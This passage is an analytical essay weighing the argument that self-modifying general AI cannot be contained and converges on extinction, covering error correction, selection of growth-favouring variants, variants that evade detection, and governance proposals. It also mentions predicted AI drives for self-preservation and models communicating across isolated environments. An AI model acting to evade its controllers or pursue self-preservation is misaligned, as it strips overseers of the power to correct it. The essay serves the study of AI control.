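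Ellen distinguishes two claims about general AI. It is "uncontainable" if nobody can guarantee that its risk of killing everyone stays below some reasonable limit, and it "converges" on extinction if that risk approaches certainty over time. The second claim is much stronger, and Landry expects extinction within a few hundred years.

### The argument in nine steps

Will Petillo, who doesn't say whether he accepts the argument, set it out with Ellen's help in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*

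1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, even through repairs, has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects lead some of its parts to favour growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours such parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
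6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore replace the others.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. General AI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, discuss a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Substrate Needs Convergence doesn't require drives. A part spreads if its effects happen to produce more copies of it. Petillo compares this to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats and then reproduces in the cats that eat them.

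Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible and leaves the proof of step 5 to others. Most of the dispute is about that step.

### Could a capable system correct its errors?

In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one participant pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. They add backups and avoid working at the limit of their abilities, so small errors cancel instead of building up. A more intelligent controller should be better at this.

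Ellen replies that backups work in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing. General AI would keep rewriting its code and rebuilding its hardware, so safeguards designed for one version would have to work on later ones. He adds that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and about 1,000 possible groups, while 20 form 190 pairs and more than a million groups.

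No controller could examine all of these, but it may not need to. The filter on unreviewed software changes kept within its limit without tracking which agent had requested what. Petillo's example is three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths no simulation can predict for long because small errors grow. But control can work where long-range prediction fails. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point in space where small deviations grow, and its operators can keep it there because they can measure the deviation and correct it with short engine burns every few weeks. It is much less clear what a controller would have to measure to keep an entire machine economy safe.

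Landry cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier disasters had led to tighter checks. The case is good evidence that checks miss things, but it doesn't show errors growing beyond correction, because investigators could still find and correct the fault.

Dakara, another participant, proposed 100 layers of defence, with the system replacing any layer that malfunctioned. If each layer failed independently one day in ten, all 100 would fail on the same day only once in 10¹⁰⁰ days. But if a shared flaw disabled every layer one day in a million, 100 layers would be hardly safer than seven.

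Accidental copying errors are easier to handle. If each copy of a bit is wrong once in 1,000 times, a majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about three times in a million, and more copies reduce the error further. But voting restores the original, and a learning machine is supposed to change. The designer could freeze the part that judges what the other parts learn, much as Ashby fixed the limits on his homeostat's needles, but that part would then have to judge behaviour that nobody had seen when it was built.

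Dakara also suggested that a superintelligent system could foresee the problem and stop modifying itself, or shut itself down. Petillo answers that someone else would then build a system that would do neither. Shutting down might also come too late for a system that had spread across the world, because the parts that were hardest to shut down would survive. Both difficulties are serious, but the first is about competition between developers, so it does not support step 5, the claim that no system of any type could have enough control.

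### From persisting to growing

Steps 3 and 4 don't establish that growth-oriented parts will take over. Suppose the number of copies of such a part grows by a factor of R each period, and the controller then removes a fraction c of them. The number of copies changes by a factor of R × (1 − c) per period. The table starts with 1,000 copies and uses R = 1.2.

| Share removed each period | Growth factor | Copies after 100 periods |
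| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.08 | about 2.2 million |
| 15% | 1.02 | about 7,200 |
| 20% | 0.96 | about 17 |

In the last row, the controller misses four copies out of five in every period and still keeps the part from spreading. If one new copy also appeared in each period, the number would settle at 25. Incomplete control can therefore produce a stable equilibrium in which some errors always remain but never take over.

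Ellen points out that selection also favours variants that escape detection. A variant that loses only 15 per cent of its copies per period would grow, and the controller would have to learn to find it. The outcome depends on whether detection improves faster than evasion, which steps 1 to 4 do not establish.

Petillo compares the problem to cancer, which the immune system usually but not always suppresses. He leaves open whether general AI would do better or worse. A larger system wouldn't necessarily do worse, since elephants have far more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer. However, the two cases differ in a way that supports the proponents' argument. Cancer harms the body it grows in, so evolution has favoured defences against it. A part that made the whole machine spread faster would help the machine and harm only us, so people would have to design the defences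 and make sure they lasted.

*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* accepts that evolution is a crude algorithm and that it took about four billion years to produce a species as intelligent as ours. It replies that evolution is a physical process, not confined to the code inside a machine. Code also spreads between machines much faster than genes spread between animals. But fast copying would also help the controller, which could distribute a correction as quickly as a harmful variant spread.

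### Sacred cows

One critic cited India's cows as evidence against the claim that evolutionary pressure eventually overrides any initial values. Most Hindus have long refused to eat cows, so an intelligent species can apparently keep a disadvantageous rule for many generations. A civilisation of machines might have a similar rule against damaging the biosphere.

Ellen answers that cows and people need almost the same conditions, that cows provide milk in return, and that some people in India do slaughter or export them. Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is young by the standards of human evolution. He thinks restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because any group that didn't restrain itself could keep growing.

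There is also an economic explanation, which is that a family without enough land for grazing can still own a cow if cows may wander. This is the strongest objection to the example, because a rule that benefits the people who follow it is little evidence about rules that put them at a disadvantage. Ellen's point about time is less convincing, because Landry expects machines to destroy life in far less than 4,000 years, though faster copying might explain the difference. Restraint also doesn't have to be universal if those who follow the rule can stop those who don't. In the table, removing a fifth of the offending copies in each period was enough.

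Step 7 also requires more than a difference in physical needs. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but chip factories operate near towns because walls contain the danger. The needs conflict everywhere only if the machines expand everywhere. Petillo claims that extinction is inevitable, so he must explain why no limit could hold. He thinks instead that sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits, given that selection acts on every part of the system all the time.

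### Why would the change have an end?

Like Holland's, the argument starts from parts that never stop changing, but it predicts where the system will end up. According to Petillo, even an AI with good initial goals may lie in the basin of an attractor that pulls it irresistibly towards unsafe conditions. To support this, proponents must show that the attractor exists and that correction can't hold the system elsewhere.

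Natural selection doesn't always settle into a fixed state, because what spreads best depends on what else is present. Learners in many games keep cycling through strategies, and traders that had succeeded in the simulated Santa Fe market did badly when they were reintroduced after the other traders had changed. The argument's proponents could reply that the machines needn't settle, as long as every state they pass through is hostile to life. The system would then stay within a bounded set of states, and it could never return to a world with people because extinction is irreversible.

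This is the best reason to expect an end state, since even a small risk adds up when nobody can undo the result. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 each year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. But if the yearly risk starts at that level and halves every decade, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The proponents therefore need a reason why control can't keep improving, so their argument depends again on step 5.

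*Limits to Control* defines an uncontrollable process as one in which some of the states its parts explore are unsafe and beyond at least one fundamental limit to control. Such a process could go wrong, but the definition doesn't establish whether or when it will.

### What would support step 5?

Landry has written out his reasoning in his own analytical language. He, Ellen and the philosopher Anders Sandberg acknowledge in a call for collaborators, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, that nobody has turned this reasoning into a mathematical theorem. They propose to start with a toy model in which simple functions of 0s and 1s represent the AI and its controller. "Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function mixes up information.

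If each output digit copies one input digit, a controller that wants a different output knows which input to change, but if the function scrambles everything, the controller can only guess. Finding one particular pattern of 20 digits then takes about a million guesses on average, compared with two if half of all patterns are acceptable. A theorem of this kind would apply to real machines only if they scrambled their inputs badly and safe outcomes were rare. It would also support only the claim that general AI is uncontainable, because the project left convergence on extinction for later work. A paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron was still listed as forthcoming in the *Limits to Control Workshop* reading list in May 2025.

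Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem. Roughly, no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. He concludes that nobody can determine whether a general AI is aligned. But a designer doesn't have to deal with every possible program, and can choose a program with provable behaviour or put a filter around one that nobody understands. The theorem also concerns behaviour over unlimited time. We can learn what a program does with a given input in its first million steps by running it. Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't complete the argument either, because it sets a minimum number of outcomes without implying that any of them is lethal.

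A theorem establishing step 5 would have to show that beyond some size, every possible controller leaves at least one harmful variant with a growth factor above 1. Researchers could test a small version of this by letting self-copying programs compete for computing time, reserving some of that time for a controller, and measuring how much the controller needs to keep growth-oriented variants rare. If the controller's share had to rise towards 100 per cent as the population grew, step 5 would look much stronger. If the share levelled off at, say, 10 per cent, step 5 would look wrong, at least for programs of that kind. Petillo and Ellen support the step with general reasoning and analogies, so it remains a conjecture.

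Ellen thinks uncontainability alone would be reason enough not to build general AI, because those who introduce a dangerous technology should have to show that it is safe. This is a better argument than the argument from convergence. Nobody has shown how to limit the risk from a machine economy that runs without people, and we can take that seriously without believing that extinction is certain.

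### Rules that can be revised

Some recent work on AI governance also treats AI as a complex adaptive system but reaches the milder conclusion that control remains possible, provided that regulators revise the rules as the system responds to them. *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, 2025) recommends early intervention, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a response. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanjeev Sanyal, Pranav Sharma and Chirag Dudani, 2024) favours partitions that keep a failure from spreading, human overrides and a specialist regulator.

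Some direct evidence supports the description of the problem. For example, Kolt and colleagues discuss the feedback that arises when developers train models on generated text, and experiments have shown that this can degrade the models. Kolt and colleagues rely more on analogies with public health and climate change for their policy lessons. Early action in an epidemic works because infections multiply, at a rate epidemiologists can estimate. Nobody has a comparable figure for harm from AI, so the analogy favours acting early, but a regulator can't use it to decide where to set a threshold. The case for partitions is more direct, since copies of one model can all fail together, but OpenAI's models have already communicated across environments that were meant to be isolated.

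These proposals don't test whether adaptable rules work better than fixed ones. Revising a rule is also a delayed correction. If regulators take two years to respond while companies update their systems every three months, each new rule addresses a system that is eight versions old. Regulators who tightened the rules again before the last revision had taken effect would repeat the beer players' mistake.

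Revising a rule also works only while someone can enforce the new one. Regulators have power over a company that needs outside chips, electricity and customers, but they might have none over a machine economy that made everything it needed. Even a regulator who rejects step 5 therefore has a reason to prevent AI systems from becoming self-sufficient.
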